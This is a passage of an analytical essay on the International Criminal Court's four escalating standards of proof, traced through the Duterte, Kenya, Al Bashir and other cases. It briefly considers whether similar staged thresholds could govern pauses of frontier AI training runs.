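# Rising Standards of Proof at the International Criminal Court, and Whether Staged AI Responses Could Follow Them

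## How the Court moves from inquiry to verdict

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The Rome Statute, a treaty adopted in 1998, created it. The ICC complements national courts, so it must leave a matter alone if a country with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it.

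The Court requires more evidence for each more serious step in a case. The Prosecutor needs a modest amount to open an investigation, more to obtain an arrest, more again to put the person on trial, and a great deal to convict. Other bodies that must act before all the facts are known could copy this arrangement, such as a future international body overseeing the training of advanced AI. Whether it would work there depends a good deal on how it works at the Court.

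### Who does what

The Prosecutor investigates and brings charges. The countries that have joined the treaty, called States Parties, elect the Prosecutor for a term of up to nine years, and nobody outside the office may give it instructions. Under the Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021), an investigation can begin when a State Party or the UN Security Council refers a matter, or when the Prosecutor acts on his or her own initiative. Except for the crime of aggression, the Prosecutor needs the judges' permission to open an investigation only when acting on his or her own initiative.

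A Pre-Trial Chamber, usually of three judges, gives that permission. It also issues arrest warrants and decides whether a case goes to trial. A Trial Chamber of three hears the evidence, convicts or acquits, and passes sentence. The five judges of the Appeals Chamber can reverse or amend a verdict or order a new trial. They also rule on earlier disputes, such as whether a suspect should stay in custody. A judge who took part in the pre-trial phase of a case may never sit at its trial. The Court has no police, so it has to ask governments to make arrests.

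Lawyers at the Court distinguish a situation from a case. A situation is a place and a period under investigation, such as the Philippines from November 2011 to March 2019, and it needs no particular suspect. A case concerns named suspects and specific charges, and a single situation can produce several cases.

The standard of proof, or threshold, is how convincing the evidence must be before a decision-maker may take a given step. The burden of proof is the duty to supply that evidence, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence falls short. Article 66 of the Statute treats the two in separate paragraphs, one requiring the Prosecutor to prove guilt and the other requiring the judges to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt. An accused who calls no witnesses and stays silent can still be acquitted. The standard rises between the Prosecutor's first request and the verdict, but the burden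 stays with the Prosecutor throughout.

### The four thresholds

| Step | Wording in the Statute | Who decides | What they see | Does the suspect have a say? | What a yes permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation (Articles 15 and 53) | "a reasonable basis to proceed" | The Prosecutor after a referral; otherwise a majority of the Pre-Trial Chamber | The Prosecutor's information or, where judges decide, the request, supporting material and victims' views | No, and there may be no suspect yet | Collecting evidence, questioning people, asking states for help |
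| Issue an arrest warrant or summons (Article 58) | "reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed a crime" | The Pre-Trial Chamber; a single judge can be enough | The Prosecutor's application, with a summary of the evidence | No | Arrest, surrender and detention, or an order to appear |
| Confirm the charges (Article 61) | "substantial grounds to believe that the person committed" each crime | A majority of the Pre-Trial Chamber | Documents, written statements and summaries, plus anything the defence puts in | Yes: the suspect can object, attack the evidence and present more | Trial on the confirmed charges |
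| Convict (Article 66) | "convinced of the guilt of the accused beyond reasonable doubt" | The Trial Chamber, by majority if its judges cannot agree | Only evidence that the parties have aired at the trial, with witnesses normally there in person | Yes, including the right to question prosecution witnesses | Up to 30 years in prison, or life; fines and forfeiture |

The Statute does not define any of these phrases, so judges have had to work out how much more each one requires than the last.

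The early steps also require more than proof. Before opening an investigation, the Prosecutor has to consider whether the matter is grave enough for the Court, whether a national court is already dealing with it, and whether there are substantial reasons to think an investigation would not serve "the interests of justice". A strong case against someone does not by itself justify a warrant, which also requires a finding that arrest appears necessary to get the person to trial, to stop them obstructing the proceedings, or to stop them continuing the crime. If a summons would be enough, the Prosecutor can ask for that instead.

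The steps also differ in what happens when the Prosecutor fails. If judges refuse to authorise an investigation, the Prosecutor can return with new facts or evidence. If they decline to confirm a charge, the Prosecutor can ask again with additional evidence. The Prosecutor can also appeal an acquittal, but once the verdict is final, neither the ICC nor any other court may try the person again for the same crime. The highest threshold thus applies to a decision that the Court mostly cannot revisit, while the Court can revisit decisions made under the low thresholds whichever way they went.

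### One case through all four: Rodrigo Duterte

Rodrigo Duterte was mayor of Davao City, in the southern Philippines, and became the country's president in 2016. His crackdown on drugs left thousands dead. The national police have reported more than 6,000 killings during his presidency alone, and human rights groups claim up to 30,000, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026). He denies authorising extrajudicial killings.

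On 24 May 2021, shortly before leaving office, Prosecutor Fatou Bensouda asked for permission to investigate. The judges had her request, its supporting material and the representations of 204 victims, according to the Manila Bulletin's *ICC set to begin probe of alleged crimes* (2021). They authorised the investigation on 15 September 2021, writing that the crime against humanity of murder "appears to have been committed" (quoted in UP College of Law, 2023). Murder counts as a crime against humanity only when it forms part of a "widespread or systematic attack" on civilians, and that element has remained part of the case since. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC Judges authorize Prosecutor to start an investigation* (2021), the investigation could cover killings throughout the country from July 2016 to March 2019, along with earlier ones in the Davao area.

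At this stage, the Prosecutor gained the power to investigate. Nobody had to show that Duterte himself had done anything, and he faced no consequences.

The investigation took three and a half years. Part of that time went to a dispute over who should conduct it, which added nothing to the proof against Duterte. Article 18 of the Statute lets a state ask the Prosecutor to defer to its own investigations. The Philippines did so, and the Prosecutor resumed work only after the Pre-Trial Chamber allowed it on 26 January 2023 (International Criminal Court, 2023). The Appeals Chamber upheld that ruling, according to the case note *Situation in the Republic of the Philippines*.

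The Prosecution passed the second threshold much faster. It applied for a warrant on 10 February 2025, marking the application urgent, and the Pre-Trial Chamber issued the warrant 25 days later, on 7 March. The Prosecution now had to show reasonable grounds to believe that Duterte himself had committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction, and that his arrest appeared necessary. The judges kept the warrant secret until 11 March, so he had no chance to reply, according to the International Criminal Court's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026). He was in the Court's custody the next day and made his first appearance on 14 March.

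He has been in custody since. The judges refused to release him in September 2025 and again in January 2026, and the Appeals Chamber upheld both refusals, according to the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026). Under Article 60, judges at such reviews decide whether the conditions for the warrant still hold. A man of about eighty therefore spent thirteen months in detention on "reasonable grounds", the second-lowest threshold, before any judge had ruled on whether the evidence justified a trial. The early steps of a staged scheme can thus have heavy consequences even though they require less proof than later ones.

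The hearing on the charges was due to begin on 23 September 2025. His lawyers argued that he was unfit to take part and asked for an indefinite adjournment, and a majority of the judges postponed it. A panel of medical experts examined him, and in January 2026 the judges found him fit. The hearing ran from 23 to 27 February 2026 without him, because he had waived his right to attend. His lawyers attended to contest the evidence, and 539 victims had permission to take part through legal representatives.

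This time the Prosecution had to show substantial grounds to believe that Duterte had committed each of the crimes charged. The International Criminal Court's judges took this to mean "concrete and tangible proof" and a clear line of reasoning. The two sides disagreed about what had to meet that test. The charging papers described 49 incidents with 78 victims, and the Prosecution called these examples of a much larger number. The defence wanted the judges to test every incident separately, so that Duterte would know the limits of the case against him.

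The judges sided with the Prosecution on this. The alleged killings were numerous, and the Prosecution placed Duterte at the top of the organisations behind them, far from any crime scene. The judges held that in such a case a charge can consist of a period, an area, an identifiable group of perpetrators and an identifiable group of victims, with particular killings as examples. A full list would either be unmanageably long or cover only a small part of what he had allegedly done. The Prosecution can add incidents within those limits without a new confirmation hearing if it gives the defence proper notice, and the trial judges may find more or fewer victims. The ABC News report from the opening of the trial lists 84 murders and two attempted murders, somewhat more than the charging papers did.

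On 23 April 2026 the Pre-Trial Chamber unanimously confirmed all three counts against Rodrigo Duterte. The first concerns killings during his time as mayor, when prosecutors say he founded and led a group called the Davao Death Squad. The second concerns targeted killings in 2016 and 2017, after he became president, and the third concerns murders and attempted murders in so-called clearance operations between 2016 and 2018. The judges found substantial grounds to believe that he was an indirect co-perpetrator, roughly, someone who carries out a shared criminal plan through other people. A day earlier the Appeals Chamber had rejected his argument that the Court had no jurisdiction. The Philippines left the Court in 2019, but the Court can still try crimes committed before then.

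Two of the three judges who confirmed the charges had also authorised the investigation, as the front page of the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the Prosecutor's request for authorisation of an investigation* (2021) shows. Largely the same people therefore applied the first and third thresholds in this case, which is not irregular.

Trial Chamber III took over Duterte's case the day after the charges were confirmed, and after another medical assessment its judges again found him fit. The trial opened on 30 November 2026, five and a half years after Bensouda's request. He pleaded not guilty.

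The Prosecution now has to prove everything again, beyond reasonable doubt and mostly through live witnesses. It must show that the killings happened, that they were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and that Duterte was responsible for them. The defence denies that there was such an attack. ABC News' *Duterte defense tells International Criminal Court drug war killings aren't crimes* (2026) reported that his lawyer, Peter Haynes, told the judges life had gone on "as normal" for the country's 110 million people. Haynes added that no court in The Hague had ever convicted anyone of crimes against humanity committed outside an armed conflict. If the judges accept that there was no such attack, the charges fail however many killings the Prosecution proves.

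By 4 December the judges had heard from Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, and Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur. Prosecutors had also played videos of Duterte's speeches, including some in which he seemed to confess to killing people himself. The defence does not dispute the speeches but accuses the Prosecution of picking the worst passages and leaving out those in which he told police to obey the law. Sessions last an hour each to protect Duterte's health. Prosecutors may call up to 100 witnesses and have about 150 hours to question them. The Court will break by 14 December. Gulf News' *From Maria Ressa's emotional testimony to Duterte's own words* (2026) puts the verdict months away, if not years. A conviction could bring a life sentence.

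### Triggers and staged responses in an AI agreement

In an agreement on AI, a frontier training run would take the place of the Court's suspect. This is the computing process that produces an AI model at least as capable as any yet built. Engineers pass enormous amounts of data through many thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its performance. The run needs large buildings and a lot of electricity, and its operators can stop it partway through.

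A trigger is a finding that, under the agreement, requires or permits a set response. The finding might be that a company is using far more chips than it declared, or that a half-trained model can already help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A staged response is a series of increasingly heavy measures. It could begin with an inquiry, in which the overseeing body questions the developer and asks for records, followed by an inspection of the data centre or tests of the model. Next would come a temporary pause while inspectors check the facts, and then a halt until the developer meets stated conditions. The drafters could attach a standard of proof to each measure, as the Rome Statute does. They would also have to decide whether inspectors must show that a run is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe. Article 67 of the Statute forbids shifting the burden of proof onto an accused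 person.

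## The Court's position: each threshold is distinct and higher than the last

The Court's judges insist that each of the Statute's four thresholds is a separate test, harder to meet than the one before, and that a judge who applies a later test too early makes an error of law. These distinctions matter because copying the thresholds would achieve little if judges applied them all in the same way.

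In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010), the five judges of the Appeals Chamber found it evident from the text that "substantial grounds to believe" and "beyond reasonable doubt" are higher standards than "reasonable grounds to believe". The wording alone would be a weak argument, because treaty drafters often use different words for the same thing. The stronger argument is that the Prosecutor can know more at each stage. Before an investigation opens, the Prosecutor has few powers to gather evidence, so the information is bound to be patchy. By trial, the Prosecutor has had years to fill the gaps. If judges demanded trial-level proof at the outset, they would in effect prevent the investigation needed to gather it.

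The consequences also grow heavier at each step, which is a further reason to ask for more proof.

### Permission to investigate

The Court first worked out the lowest threshold in a case about Kenya, where more than a thousand people died in the violence after the presidential election of December 2007. Neither a government nor the Security Council had referred the matter. Luis Moreno-Ocampo, then the Prosecutor, acted on his own initiative, so he needed permission from a Pre-Trial Chamber.

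This requirement is a political compromise. According to the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute* (2010), the countries negotiating the treaty argued until the end of the 1998 conference over whether a Prosecutor should be able to start an investigation without a referral. Opponents included the United States, China, Russia, India and Kenya. People on both sides worried that such a power could politicize the Court and ruin its credibility. A few months earlier, Argentina and Germany had proposed letting the Prosecutor act without a referral but requiring judges to review the decision before any investigation began. The judges in the Kenya decision called this proposal the decisive factor in getting the power accepted.

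A referral makes that worry less pressing, because a government or the Security Council has already backed the complaint. The Prosecutor needs the same amount of proof with or without a referral, since the Statute uses the phrase "reasonable basis to proceed" for both routes. When the Prosecutor acts alone, judges also check whether the Prosecutor has that much proof.

After a referral, judges normally become involved at this stage only if the Prosecutor decides not to investigate. This happened after the Comoros, an island state off East Africa, referred Israel's May 2010 raid on a flotilla carrying aid to Gaza. One of the ships was sailing under the Comorian flag. The Prosecutor declined to investigate. In July 2015 a majority of the Pre-Trial Chamber asked her to reconsider, and in 2017 she declined again.

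#### What counts as a reasonable basis

Moreno-Ocampo filed his request on 26 November 2009 with 39 annexes. In February the judges asked him for clarification and more information, and he sent five further annexes. The Court's staff also delivered a report on victims' views, with 407 annexes. On 31 March 2010, two of the three judges gave permission. They applied what an ICC press release (2010) called a "low threshold", but the process still took four months and hundreds of annexes.

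The Kenya judges had to define the threshold themselves. They began with the dictionary, where "reasonable" means fair and sensible, and then considered a test that the Court already used for arrests. That test came from the European Court of Human Rights, which allows an arrest when the known facts would persuade an objective observer that the person "may have committed the offence". The judges decided that the test did not suit their purpose because it protects an individual's liberty, and no individual's liberty is at stake when an investigation begins.

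The judges wrote that their check was meant to keep the Court out of "unwarranted, frivolous, or politically motivated investigations". A modest test is enough for that, so they need only find a "sensible or reasonable justification" for believing that someone has committed, or is committing, a crime within the Court's jurisdiction.

The judges gave several reasons for ranking the standard for opening an investigation below every other standard in the Statute. Because the Prosecutor is still conducting a preliminary examination, without the powers of a full investigation, the information need not be comprehensive or conclusive. The judges also do not have to decide who did what. They relied, too, on the Appeals Chamber's ruling in the Sudan case, issued eight weeks earlier. If the evidence for an arrest may support more than one reasonable conclusion, they argued, the evidence for an investigation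 "certainly need not point towards only one conclusion".

Even a low standard excludes some allegations. Matthew Cross, a lawyer in the Prosecutor's office writing in a personal capacity, examined this threshold in a chapter of Bergsmo and Stahn's *Quality Control in Preliminary Examination* (2018). He notes that an early draft of the treaty offered a choice between a "possible" and a "reasonable" basis, and that the drafters dropped "possible" in 1997. On his reading, the Prosecutor needs at least some facts behind an allegation, even one that would amount to a crime if true. The majority in the Comoros dispute seemed to want less, suggesting that the Prosecutor should accept allegations unless they were "manifestly false". Cross replies that the Statute requires the Prosecutor to evaluate the information, which is hard to do while taking nearly all of it as true. I think Cross has the stronger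 argument, because the text leaves little room for the other view.

Judge Hans-Peter Kaul, who dissented in the Kenya case, agreed that the standard is low, but he still wanted a "serious, thorough and well-considered approach" and did not think that fragments of information should meet the standard. He disagreed with his colleagues mainly about the law. He doubted that the groups behind the violence were organised enough for their acts to count as crimes against humanity.

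Passing this threshold is weak evidence of how a case will end. The Prosecutor later named six suspects in Kenya, and the Court convicted none of them. Cross points out that investigators may also later prove crimes that nobody could substantiate at the start.

#### What the Afghanistan rulings settled

The Kenya decision's view of how much the judges must review did not last. The judges reasoned that, since they and the Prosecutor apply the same phrase, they must check nearly everything the Prosecutor had to consider, including gravity and any national proceedings. The exception was the "interests of justice", which they would review only if the Prosecutor gave it as a reason for not investigating.

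In April 2019 another Pre-Trial Chamber dropped that exception. Fatou Bensouda had asked to investigate crimes in Afghanistan, including alleged crimes by the Taliban, Afghan government forces, American soldiers and the CIA. The judges accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe that crimes within the Court's jurisdiction had occurred, but they refused permission. They thought an investigation would probably fail, and so would not serve the interests of justice, because so much time had passed and the governments concerned were so unlikely to cooperate. This reasoning is flawed because it would let a government defeat an investigation by making clear that it would obstruct it.

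The Appeals Chamber overturned the refusal on 5 March 2020 and authorised the investigation itself. It held that when a Prosecutor asks for permission to investigate, judges should decide only whether there is a reasonable factual basis for believing that crimes have occurred and whether the potential cases appear to fall within the Court's jurisdiction. It left gravity, national proceedings and the interests of justice for the Prosecutor to assess at this stage, although states and suspects can raise some of these later. It also held that investigators may look beyond the incidents in the Prosecutor's request.

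This made the first threshold much more like a pure test of proof. Judges can no longer refuse an investigation because it looks expensive, unpopular or unlikely to succeed. The Prosecutor still has to consider those things, but they do not change how much evidence the judges require.

### Arrest on limited proof

Under Article 58(1), a warrant requires reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime, and the arrest must appear necessary to prevent flight, obstruction or further crimes.

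The reasonable-grounds condition concerns past events. For this condition, the ICC uses the European Court's definition, which the Kenya judges thought unsuitable for investigations. The definition comes from *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. United Kingdom*, a 1990 case about people arrested by police in Northern Ireland as suspected terrorists. The standard is low, but the British government failed to meet it. Two of the applicants had been convicted of terrorist offences about seven years earlier, and the European Court held that those convictions alone could not justify the new arrests.

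The necessity condition mostly concerns future events, and the Statute requires even less certainty for it. The arrest only has to "appear" necessary. The Appeals Chamber explained this in a 2008 ruling on the detention of Mathieu Ngudjolo, whom the Prosecution accused of leading a militia in the Congo. Judges have to ask whether the feared event is possible and need not find it inevitable.

When the Court issues a warrant to prevent another crime, it detains someone partly because of what he might do next, on evidence that would not be enough to convict him of what he has allegedly done already. The future crime must be the one in the warrant or a related one arising from the same circumstances. The judges must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect has already committed a crime, so they cannot order an arrest only because someone is dangerous. Anyone designing a pause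 for AI training would have to decide whether to keep the requirement of a past offence, because the pause may be meant to stop a harm that has not yet happened.

### The genocide charge against Omar Al Bashir

The judges gave their clearest account of "reasonable grounds" after first misapplying the standard. In July 2008 Moreno-Ocampo applied for a warrant against Sudan's president, Omar Al Bashir, over the war in Darfur. Mohamed (2010), in *The ICC Appeals Chamber Decision on the Warrant of Arrest*, counts three charges of genocide, five of crimes against humanity and two of war crimes.

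The alleged victims belonged mainly to the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa ethnic groups. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Prosecution Document in Support of Appeal* (2009) alleges that government forces killed at least 35,000 civilians outright between 2003 and 2005. It alleges that between 80,000 and 265,000 died more slowly, in the camps or from the conditions of their displacement.

Genocide requires proof that the perpetrator intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, so proof of killing on a vast scale is not enough. People seldom announce such an intention. The Prosecution had no direct proof of one, so it asked the judges to infer it from the pattern of attacks, the obstruction of aid, official statements and the government's efforts to hide what was happening.

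#### The refusal of March 2009

In the ICC's *Decision on the Prosecution's Application for a Warrant of Arrest* (2009), Judges Akua Kuenyehia, Anita Ušacka and Sylvia Steiner agreed to issue a warrant for war crimes and crimes against humanity. It was the Court's first warrant for a sitting head of state, according to the ICC's *Summary of the Decision of Pre-Trial Chamber I*. The judges split on genocide, which Kuenyehia and Steiner voted to leave out of the warrant.

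The two judges held that the genocide charge failed if genocidal intent was "only one of several reasonable conclusions" from the evidence. They found other explanations. The government might have concealed events in Darfur to hide war crimes. The official statements suggested an intention to persecute the three groups, which is a different crime from trying to destroy them. The judges also noted that prosecutors had not accused Ahmad Harun, a Sudanese minister, of genocidal intent in an earlier case, even though they had attributed harsher language to him than to Al Bashir.

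The test came from a footnote in the Prosecution's own application. The footnote cited the rule that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used at trial, under which an inferred intention must be "the only reasonable inference available on the evidence". The Prosecution believed its evidence met even that test, but added in the same footnote that a lower standard applied to warrants. The majority said it agreed with the Prosecution's statement of the law, but held the Prosecution to the trial rule.

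Ušacka dissented. She pointed out that the Statute demands more proof at each stage, and that her colleagues' test amounted to requiring proof of genocidal intent beyond reasonable doubt. In her view the inference only had to be reasonable, even if others were too. She reviewed the evidence, found that genocidal intent was one reasonable conclusion, and would have issued the warrant.

#### The appeal

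The Prosecution adopted her argument. It added that investigators rarely find direct evidence of what someone was thinking, and that having to produce so much proof so early could endanger witnesses. According to public reports, Sudanese forces had tortured people they suspected of helping the Court.

Two Sudanese organisations, a trade union federation and the Sudan International Defence Group, defended the refusal. Article 58 says that judges must be "satisfied" that reasonable grounds exist. The organisations argued that judges must therefore be certain that the evidence reaches the threshold, even though the threshold itself is low. Judges would have to be certain that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but not that the suspect is guilty.

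The distinction is sound, and one sentence of the 2009 decision fits it, where the majority wrote that the only reasonable conclusion must be that reasonable grounds exist. But in the next paragraph the majority dropped the reference to reasonable grounds and required that genocidal intent itself be the only reasonable conclusion. The majority decided the matter on this second test, which is much harder to meet.

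On 3 February 2010 the Appeals Chamber unanimously reversed the refusal. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The Statute has separate standards for arrest, for sending a case to trial and for conviction, and the standard for arrest is the lowest of these.
2. Judges deciding on a warrant should therefore not require the level of proof that belongs to either later stage.
3. At the arrest stage it need not be certain that the suspect committed the crime. Certainty is for the trial, when the Prosecutor has had a chance to present more evidence.
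4. If genocidal intent must be the only reasonable conclusion, the Prosecutor has to disprove every other reasonable conclusion.
5. Disproving every other reasonable conclusion means eliminating every reasonable doubt, which is the standard for conviction.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth and fifth steps. A reasonable doubt about someone's guilt is, more or less, a reasonable explanation of the evidence on which he is not guilty, so ruling out every such explanation leaves no reasonable doubt. The majority had named the right standard several times in its decision, so the appeals judges also checked which one it had used. They found that it had weighed the evidence by the stricter test, which was "higher and more demanding" than Article 58 allows, and had refused the charge for that reason.

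The Prosecutor wanted the Appeals Chamber to go further, find reasonable grounds for genocide itself and direct the Pre-Trial Chamber to issue the warrant. The Appeals Chamber declined and sent the question back to the Pre-Trial Chamber. Mohamed observes that the appeals judges explained what was wrong with the old test but did not define a new one, an omission that critics of the whole scheme can use. She also notes that the appeal took more than seven months after the Prosecutor got leave to bring it, and that he could have tried to add genocide at a later stage instead. She still thinks the appeal was worth the trouble, because the stricter test would surely have affected other cases.

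#### The second warrant

On 12 July 2010 the Pre-Trial Chamber issued the *Second Warrant of Arrest for Omar Hassan Ahmad Al Bashir* (2010). It now found reasonable grounds to believe that Al Bashir was responsible for genocide on all three counts: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the groups physically. The judges cited the Prosecution's application of July 2008 and its supporting material, as they had in 2009, and stated that they were using the standard of proof identified by the Appeals Chamber.

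This is about as close as a court gets to an experiment on its own thresholds. The court applied a lower test to the same application and granted what it had earlier refused. Two of the three judges were new, so the lower test may not fully explain the change. But the third, Steiner, had voted to refuse the genocide charge in 2009 and signed the warrant that included it sixteen months later.

In the second warrant, the judges also found that arrest appeared necessary on all three grounds, including the preventive one, to stop Al Bashir from continuing the crimes. This was a real concern because he was still president and commander of the armed forces. But the Court had no means of seizing him, and he stayed in power until the Sudanese army removed him in 2019.

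### Murder but not extermination

The warrants of 21 November 2024 for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister, suggest that a test that accepts one reasonable conclusion among several still does not let everything through. The ICC's *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants* (2024) announced them along with two decisions rejecting Israel's legal challenges.

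The Prosecutor had sought charges including both murder and extermination as crimes against humanity. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that shortages of food, water, fuel, electricity and medical supplies had created conditions calculated to destroy part of Gaza's civilian population, and that civilians had died as a result, including children who died of malnutrition and dehydration. They found reasonable grounds to believe that these deaths amounted to murder, but they could not determine, from material covering the period up to 20 May 2024, that all the elements of extermination were present.

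So the same deaths, on the same material, met the threshold for murder but not for extermination. Extermination requires the killing to be, or to form part of, a mass killing of civilians, and murder does not. That may well be the element that was missing, since the judges had already accepted the point about conditions of life, but nobody outside the Court can check. As Opinio Juris' *The PTC Decisions on Israel’s Legal Challenges to the Arrest Warrants* (2024) explained at the time, the decisions granting the warrants are confidential, and the public had little more than the press release to go on. On the same day, the judges issued a warrant for the Hamas commander Mohammed Deif that did include extermination.

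The finding is some evidence that judges apply "reasonable grounds" to each element of each crime, rather than asking only whether something terrible has happened. It is also provisional, because Article 58 lets the Prosecutor ask to add crimes to an existing warrant, so extermination could still be added if better evidence emerges. The warrants themselves can also be challenged. Just Security reported, some time after October 2025, that the two warrants remained in force while Israel contested the Court's jurisdiction and sought to disqualify the Prosecutor, Karim Khan, and quash the warrants he had requested.

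### Conviction and the only reasonable conclusion

Under Article 66(3), when the Prosecution relies on inference, the judges can convict only if guilt is the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The judges who considered Al Bashir's warrant wrongly applied this rule at that earlier stage.

In the Court's first verdict, in 2012, the trial judges who convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga accepted circumstantial evidence on this condition. The same condition had already changed the result of a case at the Yugoslavia tribunal. Trial judges there convicted Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, of genocide over the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. On appeal in 2004, the judges agreed that genocide had taken place and that Krstić knew what others intended, but they did not accept that his knowledge proved he shared the intention. They replaced the conviction with one for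 aiding and abetting genocide and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35.

An inference of that kind might well have been enough for an arrest warrant, because it is reasonable to suspect that a general who knows of a genocidal plan, and whose troops help to carry it out, wants it to succeed. But it is also reasonable to think that he went along with it for other reasons, and at the verdict the judges have to resolve that doubt in his favour.

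Not every alternative explanation is a reasonable one. In Bergsmo and Stahn's volume, Cross collects several attempts to define which ones are. Appeals judges at the UN tribunal for Rwanda held that a reasonable doubt must rest on logic and common sense, and have a rational link to the evidence, to a lack of evidence or to inconsistencies in it. It cannot rest on sympathy for the accused or on prejudice. Appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal added that a slight possibility that an incident happened differently does not by itself raise a reasonable doubt. The standard also applies to the elements of the crime, and judges should not test each piece of evidence in isolation, because testimony that proves little alone may prove a good deal alongside phone records and a written order.

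Under Article 74, all the trial judges must attend every stage of the trial and the deliberations, and they may not convict on facts outside the charges. They must also write a full, reasoned statement of their findings, including the minority's view if they disagree. This matters for the standard of proof because, if the judges have drawn an inference, the defence can use their written reasons on appeal to point to an explanation they failed to exclude. A suspect has no such opportunity before the judges decide a secret application for a warrant.

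The case of Mathieu Ngudjolo, whose detention produced the 2008 ruling on necessity, went from the first of these thresholds to the last. Prosecutors accused him of leading fighters in an attack on the village of Bogoro in 2003. The trial judges acquitted him in December 2012 because they did not trust some of the main witnesses and could not find beyond reasonable doubt that he had commanded the fighters at the time. They added that an acquittal did not necessarily mean they thought him innocent.

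The Prosecution appealed, arguing among other things that the trial judges had required proof beyond all doubt. In 2015 a majority of the Appeals Chamber disagreed, citing the Rwanda tribunal's definition with approval, and two judges dissented. Ngudjolo was already free by then, but he had spent almost five years in detention before his acquittal.

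## The objection that the thresholds cannot be told apart

Critics object that although the Statute uses four different phrases for its standards of proof, nobody can say how far apart the standards are. A judge may know that "reasonable grounds" requires more than a "reasonable basis" and less than "substantial grounds", but still be unable to tell whether the evidence in a case is enough. Two judges could then apply the same phrase to the same evidence in good faith and disagree, and whether someone goes to jail would depend on which judge got the case.

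### Definitions that repeat the phrase

When the Court's judges explain a threshold, they mostly offer a near-synonym. In the Kenya ruling, a "reasonable basis" became a "sensible or reasonable justification". In *Article 58*, a commentary on the arrest provision, Hall and Ryngaert admit that "reasonable grounds" leaves room for interpretation. In their view, it essentially means that a judge can reasonably conclude that the person committed a crime, but this only moves the idea of reasonableness from the grounds to the conclusion. The European Court's test is a little better because an objective observer must be satisfied that the person "may have committed" the offence, so a judge's private hunch is not enough. But the test doesn't specify how likely it must be that the person committed it.

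The Appeals Chamber could have settled this in the Al Bashir appeal, but it rejected one test without supplying another. Chile Eboe-Osuji, later the Court's president, found this odd in *The Correct Standard of Persuasion for an Arrest Warrant* (2010), published the same day. He thought the Chamber could easily have told judges to ask whether there are grounds to believe, and then whether those grounds are reasonable. But splitting the phrase into two questions does not define it, and he conceded that reasonable people differ about what is reasonable. He also pointed out that the Pre-Trial Chamber could still refuse the genocide charge. A second refusal was quite possible, because a UN commission of inquiry had concluded in 2005 that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide.

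The Court had still not fully defined the arrest standard when it issued the Netanyahu warrant in 2024, according to Just Security's *Does the Int'l Criminal Court Impose Too Low a Standard of Proof*. By then the Prosecutor had added his own phrase, "realistic prospect of conviction", for assessing evidence.

Karel De Meester recounts in Case Matrix Network's *Article 53* that the Prosecutor's office defined the lowest threshold more concretely in its draft regulations, but left the definition out of the final version. Under the draft, one way to meet the threshold was to show a realistic prospect that the investigation would produce a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to convict if it goes unanswered.

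### Whether the two lowest thresholds differ

Ramsden and Chung (2015), in *Reasonable grounds to believe*, call the arrest standard "unreasonably unclear" in their subtitle. They acknowledge that lawyers have not settled how it relates to the threshold for opening an investigation. Between them, Ramsden and Chung and the Kenya judges describe the wording of the two thresholds as "almost the same" and "strikingly similar". Ramsden and Chung nonetheless reject a single test for both steps, because a warrant, unlike permission to investigate, concerns one person's criminal responsibility.

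Manuel Ventura (2013) draws the opposite conclusion in *The 'reasonable basis to proceed' threshold*. He finds the Kenya judges' standard "practically indistinguishable" from the one for arrest, and argues that the Court should use one standard for both. He says the Prosecutor's limited early powers do not justify a lower standard, because the Prosecutor met the Kenya judges' standard without using all the powers he had. In his view, a warrant is harder to get because the Prosecutor must also produce evidence that "pins" the crime on a particular person.

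Cross takes the same side in Bergsmo and Stahn's volume. He notes that the Russian text of the Statute, which is as authoritative as the English, uses identical words for the two thresholds. He also found that the idea of ranking one below the other came from the Prosecutor's office, and that the Kenya judges adopted it with hardly any reasoning. Some writers defend the ranking by arguing that arrest takes away a person's liberty, but Cross answers that judges apply the same "reasonable grounds" standard to a summons, which leaves the suspect free. The separate requirement that arrest appear necessary protects people from needless detention.

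Ventura and Cross have the stronger argument, but it weakens the staged scheme less than it might seem to. If they are right, the Court has four steps but only three standards of proof. The second step would still be harder than the first, even under the same standard, because evidence of who did what is often the hardest to get in international cases, as Cross notes. A scheme can become more demanding by requiring proof of more things as well as by requiring more convincing proof.

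Judges have also confused the standards. In the Comoros dispute, two judges faulted the Prosecutor for passing over a reasonable explanation of the facts that favoured an investigation, and held that one such explanation was enough at that stage. Six months later the same two judges authorised an investigation in Georgia and referred to "reasonable doubts" about whether Russia's authorities were unable to investigate. A reasonable doubt is irrelevant under the lowest threshold, so they had either raised the standard or chosen their words carelessly. Cross allows that they may have meant only that the facts were unclear. The judges also cited the Court's earlier definitions together, as if these agreed, although their own "manifestly false" test looks much easier to satisfy than the one in the Kenya decision.

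### What numbers people put on the words

In 1981 McCauliff, an American law professor, sent a questionnaire to every federal district and circuit judge and to the justices of the Supreme Court (*Burdens of Proof*, 1982). She asked them to rank nine legal phrases like these and to state, as a percentage, how certain each one required a decision-maker to be. She got 195 questionnaires back.

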